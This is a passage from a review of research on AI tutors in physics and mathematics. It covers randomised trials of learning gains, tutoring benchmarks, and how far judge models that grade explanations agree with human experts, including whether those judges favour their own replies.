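Teachers can also train students to criticise AI solutions. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups of three students in a physics laboratory course. Fifteen groups prepared by solving a problem about a sphere rolling down a slope. The other nine criticised an AI solution to the same problem, guided by 15 questions about features such as its diagrams, choice of physics and mathematical steps. All 24 groups then judged OpenAI o4-mini's solution to a harder problem, in which a small sphere rolls inside a spinning bowl.

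The task was to plot the sphere's height as it rolls. The model set up much of the physics but skipped the numerical calculation, so it could describe only the general shape of the curve. Many of the groups that had prepared by solving a problem gave the answer high marks, largely because it looked polished. Several others criticised it because of their own misconceptions. The groups that had practised criticism were more likely to notice the missing calculation and the symbols that the model had not defined properly. The comparison is exploratory, with few groups and no measure of later learning, but it suggests that knowing the physics is not enough to judge an explanation of it.

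### Learning physics from a model

A student who catches every error may still learn nothing, so some researchers have run trials that measure learning gains directly.

The most favourable result in science comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared a purpose-built AI tutor with active-learning classes, in which students work on and discuss problems. Scrimba's *AI Tutors* (2026), a guide from a company that teaches coding, reports that the trial had 194 undergraduates, that the median learning gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class, and that students took less time with the tutor. Apostolakis and colleagues also describe the gains as roughly doubled.

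This was a demanding comparison, because students usually learn more in active classes than in lectures. But unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor was designed around the principles of active learning and was given verified solutions, so students did not depend on the model to solve the physics. The trial shows what a model can do with the right answers and a good lesson plan, but it can't show how much of the gain came from either of these, or from letting each student work alone and at their own pace.

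A model can still make mistakes when it is given the solution. The feedback tool in the German Physics Olympiad had an expert's outline and made errors in a fifth of cases. A newer model would probably make fewer, but that would need to be tested.

*From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) presents the model as a fellow student who may be wrong, instead of an expert. Students took a version of the Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic ideas about force and motion, before and after talking to this "AI peer". One group discussed physics misconceptions with it, and the other did a quiz with it about historical figures in physics. The group that discussed misconceptions improved significantly more. This is encouraging, because some of these misconceptions had persisted through half a semester of ordinary teaching. But the history quiz would not have helped students with the test, so the trial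 shows only that talking about forces with a model is better than talking about something else. It doesn't show whether talking with the model is better than reading a textbook for the same time.

Ruffle&Riley is a system in which two chatbot characters discuss a lesson with the learner. *Ruffle&Riley* (2023) compared it with two simpler chatbots and with reading alone. The 58 adults in the study took a seven-question test after the lesson, and scores did not differ significantly between the four groups. Learners rated Ruffle&Riley as more helpful than the other chatbots for understanding and remembering the lesson, but they spent an average of 18 minutes with it, compared with 4 minutes for those who only read.

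With so few learners, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. A later trial by Schmucker and colleagues (2024) had a similar outcome. Adak and colleagues report that the system increased engagement but gave no significant short-term learning advantage over reading. Both results come from tests taken soon after the lesson. An active conversation might help people remember more a month later, but these trials can't show whether it does.

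### Explaining an error or helping to correct it

The trial by Asher and colleagues offers the most direct evidence on whether a good explanation leads to learning, although it taught mathematics, not science. All 400 adults in the trial had failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each then attempted three practice problems and received one of four kinds of feedback, assigned at random.

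| Feedback after each attempt | Average time in the session |
|---|---|
| The correct equation | 6.8 minutes |
| The correct equation, a generic explanation and a diagram | 6.8 minutes |
| The same, plus a model's explanation of the learner's own error | 7.3 minutes |
| A conversation in which a model asked questions until the learner corrected the error | 13.3 minutes |

In one problem, a dog daycare uses 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y, leaving a 10-foot gap for a gate in one of the x sides. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One learner wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out one whole x side. A personalised explanation would have pointed out this error, whereas the Socratic tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only part of it. The learner then wrote the correct equation. If a learner had still not succeeded after six replies, the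 tutor gave the answer.

The tutor guided learners to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors, or 64%. On a test immediately afterwards, which used harder versions of the problems learners had practised, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two groups that received written explanations. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations, which would move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

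Personalised explanations produced no detectable benefit over generic ones. This is surprising because diagnosing a student's particular mistake is among the main things experts reward in a tutor's reply. The personalised explanation was added to the generic one, so it may have been redundant, and a trial that gave the personalised explanation instead of the generic one could have a different result. The three groups that received some kind of explanation, including the Socratic group, also did not score reliably higher than those who saw only the correct equation.

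The three groups that received explanations rated their feedback as more effective than the fourth group did, by 0.45 standard deviations, and felt better prepared for the test. A student's opinion of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it taught them anything, and the same may be true of an expert's opinion.

The Socratic tutor's result also calls for caution, because it only just reached statistical significance and the researchers had predicted no benefit. The trial also doesn't show what the other groups would have gained from another six minutes of practice. The Socratic group did no better than the others on two further test questions that went beyond what the learners had practised. One of these was about a fence with a missing side, the kind of problem that all 400 had got wrong at the start. Average marks for it rose from 15% to 64%, with similar improvements in every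 group, so much of what the learners gained may have come from attempting problems and seeing the right answers.

### Better homework and worse exams

The clearest case of a chatbot reducing learning comes from school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students and gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised. As Apostolakis and colleagues summarise it, these students did better on the practice problems, but their scores on a later exam without the model fell by 17%.

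The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, explains that the students often asked for the answer, so they did not build the skills that come from solving problems themselves. The researchers also thought ChatGPT's errors might have contributed. A second version of the tutor, which gave hints and had verified solutions to work from, largely removed the harm. But its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised with their textbook and notes.

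The Harvard tutor also had verified solutions and a teaching plan, so those two features don't guarantee a gain. The trials also differed in subject, student age and comparison group, and we can't tell from them which of these mattered. Students may also have used the help differently. A tutor that leads students through a planned lesson can make sure they attempt each step, but one that waits for questions depends on students to ask good ones.

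A two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, suggests that many students do not ask it for help. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomised its use in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools. According to Asher and colleagues, nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most were one or two words or a click on a suggested prompt.

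The effect on standardised test scores was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Khan Academy practice without generative AI has produced about 0.10 at the same level of use, and a review of 36 studies found an average effect of 0.32 for human tutoring. These figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough. The quality of a model's explanations can make little difference to students who rarely ask for them.

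Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reports better results from two trials that built the model into live tutoring. One was the British classroom trial of a supervised model, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. The students' improvement is evidence for the model and the supervisor together, and a student alone at home has no supervisor to stop a wrong or badly timed message.

Few trials test students again after a delay. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues did so for mathematics practice in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. Students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. Some groups had to show mastery of an exercise, which made them more likely to get three answers in a row right but did not by itself improve their results on the delayed test. Combining the mastery rule with AI help gave the most promising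 delayed results, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised.

A model may also help by choosing what a student practises. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial in high schools by Chung and colleagues (2026), which combined an AI tutor with a program that adjusted the difficulty of the exercises. Students given the adjusted sequence did better on an unaided final exam than those given a fixed one. Benchmarks that score explanations would not measure this benefit.

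### Five levels of evidence

Trials like these are rare, as Adak and colleagues showed in an October 2026 audit of 88 studies. The table illustrates the audit's five levels of evidence with the Socratic fencing tutor, and the last column counts the studies whose strongest evidence was at each level.

| Level | Kind of evidence | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reply or a component of the system works | The tutor recognises that the learner's equation is wrong | 12 |
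| 2 | The teaching is of good quality | A teacher judges that its question about the gate is a good hint | 49 |
| 3 | The task or the conversation goes better | The learner corrects the equation during the chat | 17 |
| 4 | Real learners gain | The learner does better on a test without the tutor than people who had other help | 9 |
| 5 | The learning transfers or lasts | The learner can solve a new kind of problem, or still solve the old kind weeks later | 1 |

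A score on TutorBench or SafeTutors is evidence at level 2, since it is based on a judgement of the teaching. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students did better on homework but worse on exams, which shows the gap between levels 3 and 4. The fencing trial reached only level 4, because its benefit was limited to the practised skills and nobody tested the learners again later.

Only the ten studies at levels 4 and 5 measured human learning. Many of the others had no reason to, because they had different aims, such as building a more realistic simulated student. Adak and colleagues therefore also looked at smaller groups of studies that came closer to claiming that a tutor works. Ten of the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy measured learning, as did ten of the 34 that reported some result for the learner or the task. These are still minorities, but they are larger shares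 than in the full set of studies.

The count also depends on what the audit covered. The audit included only tutors that teach mainly through conversation, and its search ended on 31 August 2026, so it missed the fencing trial. The studies mostly cover mathematics, programming and other subjects where right answers are easy to recognise. Adak and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, because the learners, the tests and the length of the tutoring varied too much.

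A study's level does not indicate how good the study is or what the tutor was compared with. A careful study of teaching quality may be more reliable than a badly run trial, even though the trial measures something closer to what students care about. The AI peer and the Harvard tutor both produced learning gains with real students, but the AI peer was compared with a quiz about historical figures and the Harvard tutor with an active physics class.

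## How far the graders can be trusted

TutorEval, TutorBench and SafeTutors all rely on judge models to grade explanations. Published figures for how well such judges agree with people range from below zero to above 0.9, partly because the judges vary in quality and partly because the figures measure different things.

### TutorEval's judge and 17 experts

Each of the 17 experts who wrote TutorEval's questions graded four models' replies to their own questions, about 50 per expert, without knowing which model had written which reply. GPT-4 Turbo graded the same replies. For each question, Chevalier and colleagues calculated the correlation between the expert's four marks for correctness and GPT-4 Turbo's four. A correlation is 1 if the two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The average over all 834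 questions was 0.60.

The average fell to 0.57 without the expert's key points and to 0.47 when the weaker GPT-3.5 did the grading, so the choice of grader mattered more than the key points. The gap between the graders was larger for presentation, where GPT-4 reached 0.69 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.37.

A correlation of 0.60 is modest for a single question. The researchers also compared the order in which the expert and the judge ranked the four replies, and this rank correlation averaged 0.58. A judge that swapped the best two replies and also swapped the worst two would score 0.6. (The average is slightly harsh, because a question counted as 0 if one grader gave all four replies the same mark and the other did not.)

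The judge did better at ranking the models overall. Fourteen of the 17 experts put the four models in the same order, and the judge reached that order on 12 of the 17 sets of questions. But the experts' average marks for these models ranged from 49% to 92%, so they were easy to rank. This is weak evidence that the judge could separate two strong models with similar scores.

### Whether GPT-4 favoured itself

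GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the four models graded, so its marks could reflect self-preference, where a judge model rates its own replies too highly. The table shows the average marks for correctness. The last column divides the marks the judge took off by the marks the experts took off. The two Llemma models are small models that Chevalier and colleagues trained on different sets of dialogues.

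| Tutor | Experts | Judge | Difference | Judge's deductions ÷ experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 49.0% | 32.9% | 16.1 | 1.3 |
| Llemma 7B (UltraChat) | 59.4% | 39.4% | 20.0 | 1.5 |
| Llemma 7B (MathMix) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 91.9% | 85.2% | 6.7 | 1.8 |

GPT-4, as judge, marked the three weaker models 16 to 20 points below the experts, but itself only 7 points below. This smaller gap may be a ceiling effect rather than favouritism, because the experts took only 8 points off GPT-4's replies, leaving few faults for even a strict judge to mark down. A judge that took off 1.5 points for every point the experts took off would deduct 12 points from GPT-4 and finish only 4 points below the experts, without favouring any model. GPT-4 actually took almost 15 points off its own replies. Relative to the experts' deductions, it was harsher on itself than on any other model.

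Comparing the marks awarded gives the opposite result. The judge gave the weaker models' replies 66% to 74% of the marks the experts gave them, and gave its own replies 93% of theirs. Deductions are probably the better guide, because a strict grader should still give a perfect reply full marks, whereas one that scaled every mark down would not. But a judge could be strict in general and still overlook its own mistakes. Chevalier and colleagues found that the key points were particularly useful for making GPT-4 grade its own replies fairly, which suggests that it grades them less fairly without the key points.

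Other studies of self-preference face the same problem, which is that a model may rate its own text more highly because the text really is better (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 2026). *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's marks for its own replies with trusted marks for the same replies. On TutorEval, GPT-4's marks for its own replies were 6.7 points below the trusted marks, so it did not overrate itself in absolute terms, but this difference does not account for how harshly it marked the other models. Self-preference also varies between models. *UDA* (2025) compared several judges on one dataset and found that they rated their own answers anywhere from 38% too low to 90% too high, relative to other judges' ratings.

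The TutorEval replies are public, so a judge from another developer could settle the question by marking them too. If its marks were also only about 7 points below the experts' marks for GPT-4 but 16 to 20 points below for the other models, favouritism would be unlikely to explain the difference.

Hiding the tutors' names does not rule out self-preference, because models have recognisable styles. In a 2025 competition, the best system for identifying which of nine tutors had written an anonymous reply scored 97 out of 100.

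### Why the agreement figures are not comparable

Srinivasa and colleagues checked TutorBench's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, on 250 examples with 2,475 rubric criteria. For each criterion, three of the 69 participating experts decided whether the reply met it. Average agreement was 0.78 between the judge and the experts, and 0.75 among the experts.

The TutorBench judge's 0.78 appears to be a raw agreement rate (the share of verdicts that match), while the TutorEval judge's 0.60 is a correlation. The two figures therefore don't show that the TutorBench judge is more reliable.

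A correlation doesn't measure how strict a grader is. If an expert gives four replies 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 marks, and a judge gives them 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the correlation is 1 even though the judge gives every reply one mark less than the expert does.

A raw agreement rate reflects strictness, but it also counts matches that happen by chance. If two graders each passed 90% of the criteria at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%. They would therefore agree on 82%, which is higher than the agreement rate between TutorBench's judge and its experts. If each grader passed only half of the criteria at random, they would agree on 50%.

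Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Models' scores on TutorBench were mostly near 50%, so the graders probably passed about half of the criteria. If so, c is about 0.5, and kappa is roughly 0.56 for the judge and 0.50 among the experts.

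Srinivasa and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.82 for the judge, using the experts' majority vote as the right answer for the 1,900 criteria with the largest weights. The formula is

F1 = 2T/(2T + A + B)

where T is the number of criteria that the judge correctly passed, A is the number it wrongly passed, and B is the number it wrongly failed. F1 also depends on how many criteria deserve to pass. A judge that passed everything would score 0.95 if 90% of the criteria deserved it, and 0.67 if half did. The best single expert scored 0.91 on a smaller set, but that expert's own rating was one of the three votes that decided the right answer.

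Even a single set of marks can give different figures for agreement, depending on the statistic used. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), an expert and a judge model both marked 100 replies from 0 to 5 for how well the replies covered an expert's teaching points. The correlation between their marks was 0.82, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.66.

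### Grading the teaching

Most of TutorBench's criteria are explicit and objective, so they are relatively easy to check. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) presents MRBench, a benchmark that focuses more on teaching. Its eight dimensions are whether the tutor notices the student's mistake, shows where it is, reveals the answer, gives correct and relevant guidance, makes the next step clear, stays consistent with what the student has said, sounds encouraging, and sounds human.

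Four people with postgraduate degrees in computer science labelled 1,596 replies from seven models and human tutors in 192 mathematics dialogues. Where two of them labelled the same dialogues, their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.71.

Two judge models, Prometheus2 (trained specifically for grading) and the small Llama 3.1 8B, then rated the replies. For GPT-4's replies, their ratings were almost unrelated to the human labels, with correlations from −0.23 to 0.10 depending on the dimension. For the weakest tutor, Phi-3, both judges' ratings of whether the tutor noticed the mistake had correlations of about −0.7 with the human labels.

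A judge that rated at random would have a correlation near 0, so −0.7 suggests a systematic cause. The judges' instructions used 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", so a judge that treated 3 as the best mark would have reversed its ratings. This cannot explain all the negative correlations, because 3 was the good mark for not revealing the answer, and most correlations on that criterion were negative too. Maurya and colleagues call the results preliminary because they tried only two judges and one prompt.

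*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build better graders. More than 50 teams took part, and most tried to predict the human labels on four of these dimensions. Each label was "yes", "to some extent" or "no".

The competition also shows why raw agreement can mislead. A program that always answered "yes", meaning that the tutor had noticed the mistake, would have been right 73.6% of the time. The organisers therefore ranked the systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 85% for that label and zero for the other two, so its macro F1 would be only 28.3%.

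The best system for each dimension scored 71.8% for noticing the mistake, 59.8% for showing where it was, and 58.3% for guidance. The middle label, "to some extent", caused much of the difficulty. When the organisers merged it with "yes", the best scores rose to 91.9% for noticing the mistake and 84.0% for locating it. People also disagreed about the labels, with a kappa of about 0.65. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would still have to learn labels that people apply differently.

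### Three judges and two science experts

The MRBench and BEA dialogues are about mathematics. *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) is about science teaching, but covers lesson materials, not tutors' replies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated 12 school science units from 0 to 3 on nine criteria and gave reasons. Two science education experts then recorded whether they agreed with each rating and with the reasons for it.

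| Judge model | Average rating | Experts agreed with rating | Experts agreed with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |

Gemini looks like the best judge, but He and colleagues deliberately chose high-quality units, and Gemini gave full marks almost every time. A program that always gave the top score of 3 might have done about as well. Without some poor units, the study can't show whether Gemini judges quality well or just scores generously. The experts also saw each model's rating before giving their own view, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

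Claude's results show that a judge can identify the right features of a lesson and still give a rating that experts reject. In one lesson, pupils designed insulation to keep water warm. Claude rated the lesson 1 because pupils did not have to explain why their designs worked, while Gemini rated it 3 because pupils used temperature data to improve the designs. Both observations can be true, so the rating depends on which one matters more.

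The experts disagreed in the same way. For a lesson on building sculptures that balance, one expert gave a 3 because pupils predicted, tested and revised their ideas. The other gave a 1 because the lesson didn't require pupils to use the concepts of force or balance. Kappa between the two experts was just under 0.5 in life science and Earth science, and only 0.29 in physical science.

People can reduce such disagreement by agreeing on how to apply a rubric. In *SciEval*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had two trained researchers score 29 science lessons with the same rubric. At first they agreed on 60.6% of the scores, with a kappa of 0.23. After two meetings about how to apply the criteria, they rescored the lessons and agreed on 89.7%, with a kappa of 0.72. They had discussed some of these cases by then, but kappa was 0.86 on 24 lessons they both scored later. Low agreement for a judge model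 may therefore mean that the rubric is vague. High agreement shows that the graders apply the same rules, but those rules may still reward the wrong kind of teaching.

### How the criterion changes the result

The choice of scoring criterion can affect results more than the choice of tutor. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) had five small open-weight models tutor a simulated student with a mathematical misconception. After five exchanges, the student tried a new problem. The study scored the same 2,250 dialogues by exact match, with a second program that accepted the right number in other forms, and with judge models that could also give credit for a paraphrase or sound reasoning. The table shows how often the student succeeded.

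| Tutor | Exact match | Right number | GPT-5-mini as judge | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.4% | 46.4% | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 43.3% | 46.4% | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| Phi-4 | 42.4% | 47.1% | 83.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 44.4% | 79.1% | 76.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.2% | 44.4% | 77.8% | 73.6% |
| Average | 42.1% | 45.8% | 81.3% | 78.2% |

Qwen2.5 ranks first by exact match, Phi-4 by the right number, and Qwen3.5 by GPT-5-mini's grades. These changes in first place could be chance because the margins are tiny. On exact match, Qwen2.5 leads Qwen3.5 by only five dialogues out of 450. But the change in the overall success rate is not chance, and a school might reject these tutors if it read that students succeeded 42% of the time and buy them if it read 81%.

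On whether the student had understood, the judge models were closer to human opinion than exact match was. Three people reviewed 100 of the clearer dialogues and decided by majority that the student had understood in 88% of them. GPT-5-mini's figure was 89%, and exact match's was 52%. Exact match agreed with the majority on 60% of the dialogues, but given the share of "yes" verdicts from each, chance would produce about 51.5% agreement, so its kappa was only 0.175. The four judge models tested had kappas of 0.79 to 0.91 on this set and 0.74 to 0.87 on 100 less clear dialogues.

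These judges decided whether a simulated student had understood, which is easier than deciding whether an explanation was good. GPT-5-mini was both a judge and the student, so the student's reasoning may have been unusually easy for it to follow. But models from two other companies gave similar results as judges.

The choice of teaching criteria can change the ranking by larger margins. According to the human labels on MRBench, GPT-4 identified 94% of students' mistakes, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Sonnet. But Sonnet avoided revealing the answer in 95% of its replies, compared with 53% for GPT-4. Either model could come first, depending on how the tester weights each dimension.

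### Educators who play the student

People can also compare whole conversations without a judge model. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025), 189 educators played students in 49 scenarios. Each educator talked to two models, one after the other, without knowing which they were. A pool of 206 educators and experts then chose the better tutor in each of the 1,333 pairs of conversations, with about three people reviewing each pair.

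This method has advantages over marking a single reply because the educator can ask a follow-up question, resist a hint or stay confused, and each model can respond in its own way. A tutor that asks a question and waits can therefore be judged on what it does next, unlike OpenAI's study mode in TutorBench.

Excluding ties, reviewers preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61% of its comparisons with ChatGPT-4o and 71% of those with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team turned these preferences into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tutor a strength s and sets the chance that tutor A beats tutor B at s_A/(s_A + s_B). A 61% win rate corresponds to a strength about 1.6 times that of the opponent. These strengths are relative, so a tutor could rank first of the five and still be poor.

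The educators who had played the students instead ranked Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equal first when asked which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal. One wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. The reviewers may have been better judges of teaching, or they may have rewarded a style that experts like but students do not need. The arena did not test anyone afterwards, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

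Educators may also be poor stand-ins for students. They usually know the subject already, so they can imitate a beginner's questions but cannot easily tell whether an explanation would clear up a beginner's confusion. Each conversation was a single session, and the method is too expensive to repeat for every new model.

Google also makes the model that won. The educators and reviewers did not know which model was which, but the Gemini product team had helped to choose the scenarios, which may have suited the model's training. In a separate test on spotting mistakes in mathematics, Google replaced the original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini then came first with 87.4%, ahead of Claude with 85.8%. A judge's bias toward its own answers could explain a gap that small, although there is no evidence that it did.

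### What a judge model checks well and badly

Judge models do best when checking whether something specific appears in the text. For the sledge problem, a judge can reliably check whether a reply gives 10 joules or mentions the forward part of the pull. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) used a model to label features of chemistry tutoring dialogues, such as the kind of move the tutor made and whether the student's answer was completely correct. Kappa with the human labels was about 0.8, though this may be slightly high because the researchers had refined the prompt on the same dialogues. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) reports agreement between 0.79 and 1.00 on five yes-or-no questions about teaching, after four workshops to clarify the rubric.

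A judge can also check facts well if it has a correct reference. Without one, it may miss an error that it would have made itself, and a second judge may miss the same error. Both judges missed such an error in about one in ten of the replies that Kasneci and Kasneci rechecked.

Judging whether a reply is useful is harder. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), people with experience of tutoring mathematics rated replies alongside a judge model. The rank correlation between their ratings and the judge's was 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but 0.54 for how useful it was. A benchmark that averaged the two could overstate how reliably its judge rates usefulness, which matters more to a confused student.

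Diagnosis is difficult for people as well. In *ExplainRoute* (2026), three teaching assistants rated replies to programming students. Their kappa was 0.71 on whether the reply gave the student something to do, and 0.57 on diagnosis. The assistants and the judge model broadly agreed on which kinds of reply were better, but differed in how generously they rated them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert, and 0.54 between two experts. When experts agree no better than this with each other, low agreement between the judge and an expert does not show that the judge is at fault.

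Asking the same judge to mark a reply again is a poor check on any of these qualities. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes one study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with a human panel's, and another in which a group of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did.

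## Whether models that answer better also tutor better

Each of these tests covers only part of a tutor's job.

| What is scored | Tests that score it |
|---|---|
| Final answer | GPQA Diamond, the school curriculum test, and parts of PhysElite, TrussTutor-Bench and MathTutorBench |
| Written steps | PhysReason, PRISM-Physics, PhysElite |
| Content of the explanation | TutorEval, TutorBench |
| Fit to the student | TutorBench, TutorMoments |
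| Firmness under pressure | TrussTutor-Bench, EduFrameTrap |
| Restraint | TutorBench (hints), SafeTutors, TutorMoments, MathTutorBench |
| Learning | Trials with real learners, such as those on physics at Harvard and on fencing problems |

The trials in the last row mostly compared one model with some other kind of help, so they can't show whether students learn more from a model that solves problems better. Evidence comparing models has to come from the other rows, and it has to include both solving and tutoring scores for the same models, which two mathematics benchmarks provide.

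### Solvers and tutors in mathematics

MathTutorBench, by Macina and colleagues, measures problem solving with 1,319 school word problems. It measures teaching with a small scoring model that compares the tested model's message to a student with a message from a real teacher. On a separate test set, this scoring model scored an expert teacher's reply higher than a novice's 84% of the time.

Each model writes its messages under two prompts. The brief one instructs it to respond like an experienced and caring maths teacher. The detailed one lists what to do, such as asking guiding questions and not overwhelming the student. The last two columns show how often the scoring model preferred the tested model's message to the real teacher's.

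| Model | Problems solved | Preferred, brief prompt | Preferred, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM | 73% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 61% | 67% |
| ScienceTutor | 62% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% |

The table as a whole gives little support for Macina and colleagues' conclusion that subject expertise and teaching appear to trade off. Across the eight models, the correlation between solving and the teaching score under the brief prompt is −0.06. Without Qwen2.5-Math, which its developers optimised for mathematical reasoning, it is +0.33. Eight models are too few for either correlation to be reliable, but the best solver, LearnLM, is also level with the best teacher under the brief prompt.

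The trade-off is clearer in SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math that researchers trained to tutor. It scores 33 points higher than the original on teaching and 15 points lower on solving.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) introduced the second benchmark, KMP-Bench, in *From Solver to Tutor*. It covers mathematics from kindergarten to grade 8. The model continues a tutoring dialogue, given instructions that describe the student and name the teaching principle to use, such as questioning or feedback. Gemini 2.0 Flash judges whether the model's reply is better than the original one in the dialogue. The model also answers sequences of increasingly hard problems.

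| Model | Problems solved | Wins on teaching criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 83.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.2% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 76.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 41.1% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that models are good at tasks with checkable answers but struggle to apply teaching principles. Subtracting one column from the other can't show this, because the teaching score is a share of wins, so a reply exactly as good as the original line would count as a tie and add nothing to the score.

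Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B have the same teaching score, although Gemini solves far more problems. Each maths-tuned Qwen model scores slightly higher on problem solving than the general model of the same size (1 point for the large pair and 5 for the small one), but about 30 points lower on teaching.

### What carries over to science

Narrow training also seems to make models worse at tutoring. Two 70-billion-parameter models specialised in mathematics, WizardMath and MAmmoTH, scored 0.5% and 2.8% on TutorEval's closed-book questions, which cover several sciences. Tulu 2, a general model of the same size, scored 59.5%.

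Other findings may not carry over. A school word problem has one numerical answer, so a tutor can often ask for the next step without explaining much. The student who asked why dehydration makes blood more concentrated wanted a reason, and a scoring model that gives hints higher scores might underrate a good explanation. In the conversations in Hazra and colleagues' benchmark, model failures such as stating rules without reasons were also about three times as common in physics and chemistry as in mathematics.

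A model's general ability also affects its scores on the two kinds of test differently. On TutorEval, which rewards a complete and correct explanation, the larger version of Llama 3 scored 16 points higher than the smaller one. On MathTutorBench, which rewards restraint, the equivalent versions of Llama 3.1 were only 2 points apart with the brief prompt. A science student who needs an explanation can therefore expect to benefit more from a stronger general model than a student who needs a hint would.

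Even so, some newer models score below older ones on TutorBench. Models that solve statics problems equally well also differ in whether they accept a student's correct work.

### Current models

A model's solving score can be a poor guide to its tutoring style, as two strong recent models show. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both solved more than 90% of the truss problems. *OmniEdu* (2026) reports their scores on other tests, along with those of the older GPT-5.4.

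| Model | MathTutorBench, hints and guidance | MathTutorBench, longer conversations | TutorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.5% | 17.6% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.9% | 84.3% | 54.0% |

Sol and Opus 5 are 77 points apart on the first MathTutorBench task but only 3 points apart on TutorBench. The larger gap is more likely due to differences in how the two models usually respond than to Sol being a poor tutor overall, because a poor tutor should have done much worse on TutorBench too. A model that usually writes out the solution would lose nearly every comparison on MathTutorBench but could still meet many of TutorBench's criteria for explanations.

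Other current models are also much better at identifying a student's mistake than at making the next step clear. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used an automated grader to score replies from four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant. The models scored 91.5% to 100% for identifying the mistake, but only 46.5% to 63.5% for making the next step clear.

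Solving ability probably does help with diagnosis, because a tutor that can't solve a problem has little to check the student's work against. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) found that each of two models marked the steps in student work more accurately on problems it had solved than on problems it had not, by 34 to 46 percentage points. Part of this gap may arise because some problems are easier both to solve and to mark.

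### Training a model on textbook conversations

One weakness of comparing finished models is that they differ in size, training data and much else. A training experiment can instead start from one model and change only its further training.

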